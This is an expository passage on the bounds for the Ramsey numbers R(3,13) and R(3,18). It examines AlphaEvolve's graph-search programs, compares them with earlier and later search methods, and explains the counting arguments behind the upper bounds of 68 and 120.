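No cyclic graph on more than 97 vertices works for R(3,18), because Coniglio and colleagues also ruled out every size from 98 to 119. The printed formula for the cyclic strategy leaves it somewhat unclear whether differences wrap around the ring. If they do not, the strategy produces what Kuznetsov calls distance graphs, for which Kuznetsov also found a maximum of 97 vertices. That second limit is slightly less certain, because the two searches agree for every k from 13 to 19 but conflict at k = 20, where Kuznetsov gives a maximum of 108 vertices but Coniglio and colleagues have a cyclic graph on 110.

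The block strategy divides the vertices into blocks of equal size and uses two sum-free sets, one for edges within a block and one for edges between blocks. The 99 vertices could form three blocks of 33, for example, or nine of 11. But two sum-free sets do not guarantee a triangle-free graph. Two blocks of five, each numbered 0 to 4, could use differences 1 and 4 within each block and 2 and 3 between them. Both sets are sum-free modulo 5, but vertices 0 and 1 of the first block are joined to each other and to vertex 3 of the second, which makes a triangle. Piwakowski's two-ring graph has no such triangles because its two kinds of differences are compatible. A program that picks the two sets independently has to check for these triangles afterwards.

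The third strategy, adaptive growth, adds a vertex to the best valid graph so far. It goes through the old vertices and joins the new one to each of them unless that would close a triangle. The new vertex's neighbours therefore form an independent set to which no other old vertex can be added. Stopping earlier would never help with the vertex being added, because extra neighbours can only destroy independent sets.

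Unlike Algorithm 2, this procedure does not try to meet the independent sets that matter, which for R(3,18) are those of 17 vertices. Whether it meets them depends on the order in which it considers the old vertices. In the seven-vertex example used earlier to extend a witness for R(3,4), going through the vertices from 1 to 7 gives the neighbours 1, 3 and 6, and going from 7 down to 1 gives 7, 5 and 2. Both choices fail. Only 1, 4 and 7 can succeed, and a greedy pass in random order finds that choice one time in seven. On a graph with 98 vertices the odds are presumably much worse, but each attempt is quick.

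The program then tests each candidate with a heuristic that looks for an independent set of 18 vertices, and discards the graph if the heuristic finds one. Otherwise, an exact solver calculates the independence number, and the program accepts the graph only if that number is at most 17. The program for R(3,21), by contrast, treats a graph as potentially valid once a heuristic has searched for long enough without success, and relies on AlphaEvolve's scorer for the exact check.

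### Which strategy produced the 99-vertex graph

Nagda and colleagues do not say whether the 99-vertex graph came from the block strategy or from adaptive growth. The cyclic strategy cannot have produced it directly. If it came from growth, the program must first have had a valid 98-vertex graph, which was not cyclic either. That graph could have come from the block strategy or from an earlier round of growth that started with a cyclic 97-vertex graph.

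Examining the graph might settle the question. If it consists of blocks that wrap around, it should have a symmetry that rotates all the blocks at once, and standard software can find such symmetries in a graph of this size. If it was built from a cyclic graph on 97 vertices, deleting the right two vertices should leave a graph with the rotational symmetry of a ring, and there are only 4,851 pairs to try.

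The second possibility would be more interesting because the method would be so simple. A conventional program, without a language model, could list every cyclic (3,18)-graph on 97 vertices and try to add two vertices to each, one at a time. If it found a 99-vertex graph, the old lower bound of 99 would have lasted 20 years mainly because nobody had tried hard enough to improve it.

### Old techniques in new combinations

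Nearly all the techniques in the two programs are older than AlphaEvolve. Kalbfleisch used cyclic graphs in 1966, Piwakowski used blocks in 1996, and Exoo let the weights vary in the search for R(3,11). The least standard part is how Algorithm 2 adds a vertex. It targets the independent sets of 12 vertices, then tests several candidates with short annealing runs. Nagda and colleagues leave R(3,13) and R(3,18) out of their comparison with earlier methods, so they don't argue in detail that either program is new.

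Their clearest case for novelty is the program for R(4,10), a number for which AlphaEvolve only matched the record. This program builds cyclic graphs at random, but makes differences that appear in successful graphs more likely to appear in later ones. It also stores near misses for each graph size and, when it cannot find a valid graph from scratch, repairs one of them with tabu search.

This is a sensible design, and the combination may well be new for Ramsey numbers, although the separate ideas are older. Exoo and Tatarevic also repaired their best cyclic near misses edge by edge. Learning which choices tend to appear in good solutions is the basis of estimation-of-distribution algorithms, which researchers have used on other search problems since the 1990s.

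Other programs sound more original than they are, because many of their parts have grand names. In the R(5,8) program, "fractal mirror initialization" means copying an existing vertex's neighbours and changing about 15% of them. In the R(4,19) program, "quantum teleportation" means replacing two differences with their sum and their difference.

One of these parts probably does nothing useful. When the R(4,16) program gets stuck, it multiplies every difference by a number that has no common factor with the number of vertices. This only renumbers the vertices, so the program stays in the same local minimum. AlphaEvolve can easily keep such a step because it scores the whole program, and a useless step that takes little time barely affects the score.

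The choice of starting graphs also shows that the language model knew the literature. The R(4,13) program begins with the cyclic graph whose differences are the cubes modulo 127, the same graph Exoo and Tatarevic used for that number. Knowing the literature helps in writing a search program, but it is different from inventing a method.

In its program for R(3,16), AlphaEvolve may have rediscovered an idea that was not in the literature. One of the program's starting constructions labels each vertex with a pair of numbers, the first modulo p and the second modulo q. If p and q have no common factor, the result is a cyclic graph. With 81 vertices, however, 9 × 9 and 3 × 27 give graphs that need not be cyclic. Exoo's record graph for R(3,16), built by an unpublished method, may be one of these. AlphaEvolve matched that record, and its program at least documents a way to do so. Nagda and colleagues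 rightly count such documentation among the benefits of their work.

### A separate program for each number

The programs did not work for Ramsey numbers other than their own. Some could hardly have done so, because they contain details that suit only one number. The R(3,19) program starts from a particular cyclic graph on 56 vertices, and the R(3,22) program from another on 101. The R(4,17) program tries only graphs with 199 to 215 vertices. But the outline of Algorithm 3 contains nothing specific to R(3,18) except the number 18 and the starting size of 60, and it would make as much sense for R(3,17) or R(3,19). If the program failed on those too, its success on R(3,18) must have depended on luck or on details missing from the outline.

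The list of results also has gaps. The table gives the number of vertices in the largest cyclic graph, the record graph before AlphaEvolve, and AlphaEvolve's best graph.

| k | Largest cyclic (3,k)-graph | Record before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 48 | 52 | no entry |
| 13 | 57 | 59 | 60 |
| 14 | 63 | 66 | no entry |
| 15 | 72 | 73 | no entry |
| 16 | 78 | 81 | 81 |
| 17 | 91 | 91 | 91 |
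| 18 | 97 | 98 | 99 |
| 19 | 105 | 105 | 105 |
| 20 | 110 | 110 | 110 |

An ordinary search of cyclic graphs can match the records for k = 17, 19 and 20, so AlphaEvolve's results there are not very informative. Kolodyazhny's records for k = 12, 14 and 15 require non-cyclic graphs, but so does the record for k = 16, which AlphaEvolve matched. The record for k = 15 is only one vertex above the cyclic limit, so it looks attainable. If AlphaEvolve tried R(3,12), R(3,14) and R(3,15) and fell short, its success rate is lower than it appears from the published table. If Nagda and colleagues never tried them, the omission is odd, since these are the closest neighbours of R(3,13).

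### How general the method is

Nagda and colleagues write that earlier lower bounds came from specially written search algorithms, each of which produced "a handful of results". They describe AlphaEvolve as "a single meta-algorithm" that produced the search algorithms for all of their own bounds.

The first version of the paper covered 28 Ramsey numbers for which AlphaEvolve had matched or improved the best lower bound. The April 2026 version describes programs for 33, of which nine improved the bound and 24 matched it. These figures leave out R(3,3) and R(3,4). The search used the same scoring rule for all 33 numbers, which run from R(3,5) to R(6,7).

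The next table shows the nine improvements and how each program searched.

| Number | Old bound | New bound | How the program searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| R(3,13) | 60 | 61 | Cyclic start, then added vertices and annealing |
| R(3,18) | 99 | 100 | Cyclic graphs, blocks and greedy growth |
| R(4,13) | 138 | 139 | Cubes modulo 127, then added vertices and tabu search |
| R(4,14) | 147 | 148 | Cyclic graphs only |
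| R(4,15) | 158 | 159 | Algebraic start, then annealing with a tabu list |
| R(4,16) | 170 | 174 | Cyclic graphs only |
| R(4,18) | 205 | 209 | Cyclic start, then added vertices |
| R(4,19) | 213 | 219 | Cyclic graphs |
| R(4,20) | 234 | 237 | Cyclic graphs, then added vertices |

The first version of the paper improved five bounds, each by one. The revisions added larger improvements, of three to six, found by programs that rely mainly on cyclic graphs. A conventional search would have had the best chance in those cases, because cyclic graphs leave so few choices to make. R(3,13) and R(3,18) are better evidence of AlphaEvolve's ability, even though each bound rose by only one, because no cyclic graph could have improved either.

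AlphaEvolve's procedure for producing programs is general, but the programs themselves are as specialized as the ones people wrote before. A mathematician who writes a new program for each Ramsey number also has a general method in this sense. AlphaEvolve's practical advantage is that it requires less human work, since the researchers wrote one scoring rule instead of 33 search programs.

Exoo and Tatarevic improved 28 bounds in a single paper, 18 of them for two colours, so it is also an exaggeration to say that earlier algorithms each produced only a handful of results. Nine of the two-colour bounds came directly from cyclic graphs and the other nine from a few related constructions. Several of the gains were larger than most of AlphaEvolve's, and the bounds for R(6,9) and R(6,10) each rose by six.

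Coniglio and colleagues went further, using a single program to improve the best bounds found by others for 25 of the numbers from R(3,24) to R(3,49), by between 2 and 11. The program treats the choice of differences as an optimization problem with yes-or-no variables and uses a commercial solver, which adds constraints whenever it finds a forbidden set. They varied the solver's settings for the harder cases, and the work took several months, but they did not need a new algorithm for each number.

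Unlike AlphaEvolve's programs, the solver that Coniglio and colleagues used works only on small cases unless the graphs are required to be cyclic. Without that requirement, it found the largest witnesses for R(3,5), R(3,6) and R(3,7) within 30 minutes each, but failed to find one for R(3,8) in 30 minutes or for R(3,9) in an hour. It could not have found an irregular graph on 60 vertices that way. Coniglio and colleagues also worked on much larger Ramsey numbers, for which fewer people had tried to set records than for R(3,13).

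AlphaEvolve has no public implementation, as *TurboEvolve* (2026) points out, so outsiders cannot easily compare its evolutionary loop with simpler ways of using a language model.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) provides the closest available evidence. It compares AlphaEvolve's published results on nine other problems with those of two much simpler methods, one in which the language model writes programs independently and one in which it writes them in sequence, each conditioned on earlier ones. The independent programs matched or beat AlphaEvolve on two problems and the sequential ones on four, probably with a much smaller budget and less expert guidance. AlphaEvolve came out ahead on five, but it may have had far more computing time. The comparison appeared a month before the Ramsey results.

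### Later records by other methods

In August 2026, *Ramsey number R(4,20) ≥ 252* (Yu, 2026) beat AlphaEvolve's lower bound of 237 for R(4,20) by 15. Yu searched cyclic graphs on 251 vertices, sorting the 125 possible distances into five classes of 25 based on fifth powers modulo 251. The search drew distances at random from two classes at a time, avoiding any that would create a clique of four vertices, then refined the selection by annealing. The resulting graph also raises the bound for R(4,21) from 242 to 252.

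AlphaEvolve's program for R(4,20) also searched cyclic graphs, but only those with 180 to 240 vertices. Its final phase could add up to four more, so a graph on 251 vertices was out of its range. The only particular reason to stop there was the old record of 234. Yu looked higher because the known bound jumped from 242 for R(4,21) to 314 for R(4,22), which suggested that the bound of 242 was weak. The record for R(4,22) came from fourth powers modulo 313, so fifth powers modulo 251 were natural to try next.

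AlphaEvolve had used a similar idea in its program for R(4,18), which groups distances into classes related by multiplication, but the description of the R(4,20) program mentions no such grouping. One disadvantage of evolving a separate program for each number is that a good idea for one does not automatically carry over to the next. A person working on R(4,18) and R(4,20) would probably have tried the idea on both. Yu used the language model Grok 4.6 to search the literature, check calculations and help with writing, but does not credit it with the construction.

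Cremer's October 2026 bounds for R(6,8) and R(8,10) came from copying a vertex of a published record graph and repairing the result. OpenAI's Codex was the coding agent. Cremer set the goals and proposed techniques, including one from the winning entry in a Christmas tree packing contest.

The search for R(8,10) started from Kuznetsov's cyclic graph on 342 vertices. Copying one vertex created 10,146 forbidden sets, which four runs totalling about half an hour reduced to 102, 30, 6 and finally none. Cremer had the 343-vertex graph less than two hours after first asking the agent to improve a bound. Reaching 344 vertices took longer, with ten half-hour runs needed just to cut the forbidden sets from 19,271 to seven.

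One person did this work with a coding agent, a desktop computer and later up to 76 processor cores. Three more graphs on 343 vertices came from separate ChatGPT sessions with GPT-6 Pro. Each session began with the same one-sentence prompt, "Improve the Ramsey lower bound for R(8, 10)", and needed no further instructions. This is the strongest evidence so far that a language model can improve a Ramsey bound without an evolutionary loop like AlphaEvolve's.

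The same prompt might not have worked for R(3,13). The old lower bound for R(8,10) was 343 and the upper bound is 4,402, so the lower bound may have been easy to improve. GPT-6 Pro is also probably stronger than the model that wrote AlphaEvolve's programs. Cremer reports no attempt at R(3,13) or R(3,18) and cautions that the successful runs are not a controlled comparison of search methods.

theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, called Cremer's paper a reasonable use of AI because theory offers so little help with these bounds, but said the progress was "not that big".

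## The upper bounds of 68 and 120 and the gap that remains

R(3,13) lies between 61 and 68, and R(3,18) between 100 and 120. AlphaEvolve's graphs raised each lower bound by one, which leaves eight possible values for R(3,13) and 21 for R(3,18).

Goedgebeur and Radziszowski proved the upper bound of 68 in *New Computational Upper Bounds for Ramsey Numbers R(3, k)* (2012). The bound of 120 comes from a private communication by Jörgen Backelin in 2017. Radziszowski's survey still listed both in April 2026, and no later paper appears to have lowered either.

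### Bounds with short proofs

The oldest upper bound follows from two facts explained earlier. A vertex of a (3,k)-graph has at most k − 1 neighbours, and removing it and its neighbours leaves a (3,k − 1)-graph, which has at most R(3,k − 1) − 1 vertices. The whole graph therefore has at most R(3,k − 1) + k − 1 vertices, and

R(3,k) ≤ R(3,k − 1) + k

R(3,2) is 3, because a graph on three vertices either is a triangle or has two vertices with no edge between them. Adding 3, then 4, and so on up to k gives R(3,k) ≤ k(k + 1)/2, so R(3,13) is at most 91 and R(3,18) is at most 171. Paul Erdős and George Szekeres proved this in 1935 as a case of an upper bound for all Ramsey numbers. *Some Recent Results in Ramsey Theory* (Morris, 2026) gives the general proof.

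The recursion's bound can be lowered by 1 whenever k and R(3,k − 1) are both even. In a graph that reached R(3,k − 1) + k − 1 vertices, every vertex would need exactly k − 1 neighbours. The number of vertices and the degree of each would then be odd, so the degrees would have an odd sum, which is impossible because that sum is twice the number of edges. This correction gives R(3,4) ≤ 9, the true value. Applying it at every second step lowers the two bounds to 86 and 163.

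James Shearer found a much better method in 1983. It builds an independent set by picking a vertex at random, deleting it and its neighbours, and repeating on what is left. In a triangle-free graph on 78 vertices, each of degree 12, every pick deletes at most 13 vertices, so there are at least six picks. The first pick deletes 144 edges, 12 at each of the 12 neighbours, with none counted twice because no two neighbours are adjacent. The remaining 65 vertices keep 324 of the original 468 edges, so their average degree is just under 10. Later picks therefore tend to delete fewer vertices, and the independent set grows well beyond six vertices.

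Shearer proved that a triangle-free graph on n vertices with average degree d has an independent set of at least n × f(d) vertices, where

f(d) = (d ln d − d + 1) / (d − 1)²

Every triangle-free graph on 78 vertices has an independent set of 13. If some vertex has 13 or more neighbours, those neighbours contain such a set. Otherwise the average degree d is at most 12. Since f(d) increases as d decreases, f(d) is at least f(12), which is about 0.1555. The graph then has an independent set of at least 78 × f(12) vertices. This product is a little over 12, so the set has at least 13 vertices, and R(3,13) ≤ 78. The same argument with f(17), which is about 0.1256, gives R(3,18) ≤ 136.

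In 1991 Shearer improved the formula by letting each vertex contribute according to its own degree. The new f starts at f(0) = 1 and continues with

f(d) = (1 + (d² − d) f(d − 1)) / (d² + 1)

*A short proof that R(3,k) = Θ(k²/log k)* (Harris, Hefty and colleagues, 2026) gives the complete proof in about a page. Since f(2) = 2/5, the five-cycle must have an independent set of 5 × 2/5 = 2 vertices, which is its independence number. The formula also gives the exact values of R(3,3), R(3,4) and R(3,5). For larger k its bounds are weaker than the best known ones, but f(12) ≈ 0.1660 and f(17) ≈ 0.1341 give R(3,13) ≤ 73 and R(3,18) ≤ 127.

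The simple recursion does about as well if it starts from the best bounds for the previous Ramsey numbers. R(3,12) ≤ 59 gives R(3,13) ≤ 72, and R(3,17) ≤ 109 gives R(3,18) ≤ 127. Those starting bounds come from the same edge-counting method that produced 68 and 120.

| Method | Upper bound for R(3,13) | Upper bound for R(3,18) |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős–Szekeres formula | 91 | 171 |
| Recursion with the correction for even numbers | 86 | 163 |
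| Shearer, 1983 | 78 | 136 |
| Shearer, 1991 | 73 | 127 |
| Recursion from the best bounds for R(3,12) and R(3,17) | 72 | 127 |
| Counting edges | 68 | 120 |

### The edge-counting method

The recursion gives a looser bound than necessary because it counts vertices and ignores edges. Suppose a (3,13)-graph had 71 vertices, the most the recursion allows. Every vertex would need degree 12, since removing a vertex of lower degree and its neighbours would leave a (3,12)-graph on 59 or more vertices. The graph would therefore have 71 × 12 / 2 = 426 edges. Removing a vertex and its neighbours would delete 144 of them and leave 282 edges on 58 vertices. But a (3,12)-graph on 58 vertices needs at least 316 edges to avoid independent sets of 12, so the 71-vertex graph cannot exist.

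The number e(3,k,n) is the smallest number of edges in any (3,k)-graph on n vertices, or infinity if no such graph exists. For example, the three (3,4)-graphs on eight vertices have 10, 11 and 12 edges, so e(3,4,8) = 10. Since R(3,4) = 9, e(3,4,9) is infinite. Proving that R(3,k) ≤ n is equivalent to showing that e(3,k,n) is infinite.

To do this for a hypothetical (3,13)-graph G on 68 vertices, let e be its number of edges. Pick a vertex v of degree d, and remove it and its neighbours:

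1. The number of deleted edges is the sum of the neighbours' degrees. This counts every deleted edge once, because no two neighbours are joined.
2. The remaining 67 − d vertices form a (3,12)-graph, which has at least e(3,12,67 − d) edges.
3. So e is at least the sum of the neighbours' degrees plus e(3,12,67 − d).

Now average step 3 over all 68 choices of v. A vertex of degree d is a neighbour of d others and contributes d each time, so it adds d² to the total. The average sum of the neighbours' degrees is therefore the same as the average of d². This gives the central inequality:

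e ≥ the average over all vertices of d² + e(3,12,67 − d)

The number of edges is also half the sum of the degrees, which equals the average of 34 × d over all vertices. The next table compares the two quantities for each possible degree d, using the lower bounds on e(3,12,n) that Goedgebeur and Radziszowski proved.

| Degree d | Vertices left | Fewest edges on them | Needed: d² plus those edges | Available: 34 × d | Shortfall |
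|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 55 | 269 | 413 | 408 | 5 |
| 11 | 56 | 283 | 404 | 374 | 30 |
| 10 | 57 | 299 | 399 | 340 | 59 |
| 9 | 58 | 316 | 397 | 306 | 91 |

A vertex of degree 8 or less would leave a (3,12)-graph on at least 59 vertices, which is impossible. Every row has a shortfall, so no mixture of degrees can satisfy the inequality. Even a 12-regular graph, which has the maximum of 68 × 12 / 2 = 408 edges, would need 413. So no (3,13)-graph on 68 vertices exists, and R(3,13) ≤ 68.

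The figure of 269 comes from applying the same inequality one level down, to (3,12)-graphs on 55 vertices. Each vertex of degree 10 has a surplus of 5 edges, and each vertex of degree 9 has a shortfall of 15.5. The graph with the fewest edges should therefore have as many vertices of degree 9 as the surpluses can cover. They can cover 13, but the sum of the degrees must be even, which leaves 12 vertices of degree 9 and 43 of degree 10. This gives (12 × 9 + 43 × 10) / 2 = 269 edges. No other mixture of degrees gives fewer edges.

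The chain ends in lists of actual graphs. Goedgebeur and Radziszowski used computers to find e(3,9,n) for every n and e(3,10,n) for n up to 34, which took nearly all of their 50 years of processor time. They needed 4.8 of those years to show that no (3,10)-graph on 39 vertices has 150 edges or fewer, a step towards R(3,11) ≤ 50. For k ≥ 11, they only did arithmetic on vertex degrees, which took almost no computing.

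Their table also limits the number of edges in AlphaEvolve's graph. It gives e(3,13,60) ≥ 289, so the 60-vertex graph has between 289 and 360 edges, while the degree limits given earlier allowed as few as 210. A 61-vertex graph, which would raise the lower bound again, would need between 303 and 366 edges.

### What a bound of 67 would take

On 67 vertices the same calculation narrowly fails. A vertex of degree 12 leaves 54 vertices, and the best bound in the 2012 tables is e(3,12,54) ≥ 255. Such a vertex then requires 144 + 255 = 399 edges, and 402 are available. For the calculation to work, it would need e(3,12,54) ≥ 259.

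The inequality still tightly constrains a 67-vertex graph. Each vertex of degree 12 has a surplus of only 3, while each vertex of degree 11 has a shortfall of 21.5. At most eight vertices can therefore have a degree below 12, and the graph must have between 398 and 402 edges.

Raising the bounds on e(3,11,43) from 159 to 162 and on e(3,11,44) from 170 to 173 would be enough, because the inequality then gives 259 for e(3,12,54). Those two bounds depend mainly on (3,10)-graphs with 34, 35 and 36 vertices, and Goedgebeur and Radziszowski determined the minimum number of edges only for 34. More computing could close the gap, but it could also find graphs with too few edges for this approach to work. Radziszowski mentions later improvements to some bounds on e(3,k,n), but none has lowered the upper bound of 68.

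Removing a vertex of degree 12 and its neighbours from a 67-vertex (3,13)-graph would leave a (3,12)-graph on 54 vertices, but the largest known has 52. If R(3,12) is 53, the recursion alone gives R(3,13) ≤ 66. Likewise, if R(3,17) is 92, the recursion gives R(3,18) ≤ 109, which is one less than 92 + 18 because both terms are even. Much of the gap for R(3,13) and R(3,18) therefore comes from the gaps for smaller Ramsey numbers.

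### The computing behind R(3,10) ≤ 41

Lowering an upper bound by one can take a lot of work. Goedgebeur and Radziszowski went through about 80 million (3,8)-graphs to lower the bound on R(3,10) from 43 to 42. Angeltveit (2025) needed nearly 2,000 times as many to lower it to 41 in *R(3, 10) ⩽ 41*, the journal version of the proof described earlier.

To restore a vertex and its d neighbours, the program joins each neighbour to an independent set of the remaining graph. It tries every way to assign d such sets and rejects an assignment as soon as it creates a forbidden independent set.

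Angeltveit reduced the computation most by considering only maximal independent sets, those to which no vertex can be added. If an assignment works with smaller sets, it also works with larger ones, because extra edges cannot create an independent set. This typically cut the number of assignments by several orders of magnitude. The program could then process about 250 graphs per second on each processor core, and the last stage took three months of processor time.

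That stage produced no graphs, as the proof requires, but a programming error could have given the same result. Angeltveit therefore had the program produce a large number of (3,10)-graphs on 38 vertices and confirmed that none of them extended even to 40 vertices. Deleting a vertex from each listed graph and extending it again in every possible way produced no graphs missing from the lists. The counts also agreed with those of Goedgebeur and Radziszowski wherever theirs were complete, which is good evidence for the tables behind the bound of 68 too.

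Proving R(3,13) ≤ 67 the same way would take far more computation. Angeltveit's lists stopped at (3,9)-graphs, while a direct attack on 67 would need to deal with every (3,12)-graph on 54 vertices with at most 258 edges, three levels further up. There may well be no such graphs, but proving that would be the main difficulty.

Tatarevic's proof of the four-colour bound mentioned earlier follows a similar plan. A counting argument and a classification of small neighbourhoods leave a limited number of cases, which two logic solvers eliminate. Tatarevic also checked the mathematical reductions in Lean. Nobody appears to have tried this combination on R(3,13).

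### Backelin's bound of 120

There is no published proof that R(3,18) ≤ 120. Radziszowski cites the personal communication from 2017 and explains that the improvement came from better lower bounds on e(3,k,n). Many of Backelin's results are in the manuscript *Contributions to a Ramsey Calculus*, which had passed 500 pages by 2012 and relies on computer results as little as possible. Goedgebeur and Radziszowski did not use it in their proofs because it was unpublished, but they quoted some of its bounds for comparison.

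One part of this work is public. Every triangle-free graph with n vertices and independence number α has at least 6n − 13α edges. In *Edge number critical triangle free graphs with low independence numbers*, Backelin (2013) determined all the graphs with exactly that many edges, answering a question from Radziszowski and Donald Kreher. Backelin writes that describing such graphs is often crucial for improving Ramsey bounds.

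The public inequality is far too weak to prove the upper bound of 120 by itself. A 17-regular (3,18)-graph on 120 vertices would have 1,020 edges. Removing a vertex and its neighbours would delete 289 of them, leaving a (3,17)-graph with 102 vertices and 731 edges. Ruling this out by counting edges would require showing that every (3,17)-graph on 102 vertices has at least 732 edges. The inequality gives only 6 × 102 − 13 × 16 = 404, and a stronger one from the unpublished manuscript gives 438. The remaining improvement has to come from many separate bounds for particular values of k and n.

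So the lower and upper bounds on R(3,18) rest on very different evidence. Anyone can download the 99-vertex graph and check it, but checking the bound of 120 means asking Backelin for the argument. Backelin's record is a reason for confidence. For example, Backelin had R(3,16) ≤ 98 in 2004 without publishing it, and Goedgebeur and Radziszowski later proved the same bound by computer. A cautious reader can use the weaker upper bound of 127, which follows from Shearer's one-page proof.

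Goedgebeur and Radziszowski stopped at R(3,16), but thought their method would probably give new bounds on R(3,k) for some k from 17 to 21. Publishing that calculation for k = 18 would be useful even if it only matched the existing upper bound of 120.

### Effects on other Ramsey numbers

A new lower bound for one Ramsey number can improve others, because some constructions combine small witnesses into larger ones. The next table shows the results of applying the main inequalities in Radziszowski's survey to the lower bounds of 61 and 100.

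| Inequality | Bound it now gives | Bound in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| R(3,3m + 1) ≥ 4R(3,m + 1) − 3 | R(3,37) ≥ 241 | 267 |
| R(3,4m + 1) ≥ 6R(3,m + 1) − 5 | R(3,49) ≥ 361 | 402 |
| R(5,l) ≥ 4R(3,l − 1) − 3 | R(5,14) ≥ 241 | 267 |
| R(5,l) ≥ 4R(3,l − 1) − 3 | R(5,19) ≥ 397 | 411 |
| R(3,p + q − 1) ≥ R(3,p) + R(3,q) + p − 2, for p ≤ q | R(3,25) ≥ 133 | 154 |
| The same, with p = 13 and q = 18 | R(3,30) ≥ 172 | 197 |
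| The same, with p = q = 18 | R(3,35) ≥ 216 | 248 |

None of these is an improvement. The only gain is for R(3,69), which is too large for the survey's tables. The second inequality gives it a lower bound of 6 × 100 − 5 = 595, up from 589 with the old bound for R(3,18). This is probably still weak, because the survey's bounds rise by about 11 per step between R(3,41) and R(3,49), and at that rate they would reach roughly 630 by R(3,69). A direct search for cyclic graphs would probably give a higher bound than 595.

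The 60-vertex graph also matches a record for a related number. Goedgebeur and Van Overberghe had found a triangle-free graph on 60 vertices in which any 14 vertices have at least two edges among them. AlphaEvolve's graph also has this property. If some 14 of its vertices had only one edge among them, removing one end of that edge would leave an independent set of 13, which the graph does not have. AlphaEvolve's graph meets a stricter condition on the same number of vertices, so it strengthens the earlier result.

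Such inequalities often produce no new bounds. Cremer applied them to the new bounds for R(6,8) and R(8,10) and found no further improvements among the Ramsey numbers R(r,s) with r and s up to 10.

### The growth of R(3,k) for large k

For large k, R(3,k) lies between ½ × k²/ln k and k²/ln k, up to a relative error that tends to zero as k grows. The upper constant, 1, follows from Shearer's theorem of 1983. For the lower bound, Jeong Han Kim proved in 1995 that some positive constant works, and by 2013 the best known constant was 1/4. Campos, Jenssen, Michelen and Sahasrabudhe raised it to 1/3 in *A new lower bound for the Ramsey numbers R(3,k)* (2025) and conjectured that the true constant is 1/2. A few months later, Hefty, Horn, King and Pfender proved that it is at least 1/2 in *Improving R(3,k) in just two bites* (2025).

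For k = 13, k²/ln k is about 66, and for k = 18 it is about 112. Both numbers fall inside the ranges that are still open, but that does not make them reliable estimates. The table compares the formula with what is known.

| k | k²/ln k | R(3,k) | R(3,k) divided by k²/ln k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.2 | 6 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 15.5 | 14 | 0.90 |
| 7 | 25.2 | 23 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 30.8 | 28 | 0.91 |
| 9 | 36.9 | 36 | 0.98 |
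| 13 | 65.9 | 61 to 68 | 0.93 to 1.03 |
| 18 | 112.1 | 100 to 120 | 0.89 to 1.07 |

If the conjecture is right, the last column must eventually fall to 0.5, but the known values rise from 0.73 to 0.98. With the conjectured constant of 1/2, the formula gives only 33 for k = 13 and 56 for k = 18, far below the lower bounds proved by graphs that anyone can check. The formula with the constant 1 is close at this size, but the theorems don't explain why.

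The reason is the error terms. Shearer's 1991 theorem says that a triangle-free graph with maximum degree 12 and no independent set of 13 has at most 144 / (12 × f(12)) vertices. For large degrees d, the product d × f(d) differs from ln d by at most a constant, which the growth law leaves out. For d = 12, the product is 1.99, while ln 12 is 2.48. The correct product gives a limit of 72 vertices. Using ln 12 would give a limit of 57, but the 60-vertex graph exceeds that. The relative discrepancy shrinks slowly and is still about a tenth at d = 1,000.

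The lower-bound constructions are even less suited to small graphs. To build a triangle-free graph on n vertices, Harris and colleagues start with two random graphs on n/(ln n)² vertices each. They replace every vertex with a group of vertices, overlay the two resulting graphs at random, and delete edges to remove the triangles. For n = 60, n/(ln n)² is less than 4, so each random graph would have only about three vertices. The proof works because the groups become numerous and well mixed as n grows, but with 60 vertices there are only a few groups and they are poorly mixed.

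The main open question about the growth law is whether Shearer's bound can be doubled for large d. Morris points out that most independent sets in a random graph of degree d have about the size that Shearer guarantees, while the largest are about twice as big. If every triangle-free graph of large enough degree had independent sets of the larger size, the upper constant would fall from 1 to 1/2 and match the lower one. Even a 1% improvement would be a major breakthrough. But such a theorem would apply only for large d, and it would lower the bounds of 68 and 120 only if its error terms were explicit and already small at degrees 12 and 17.
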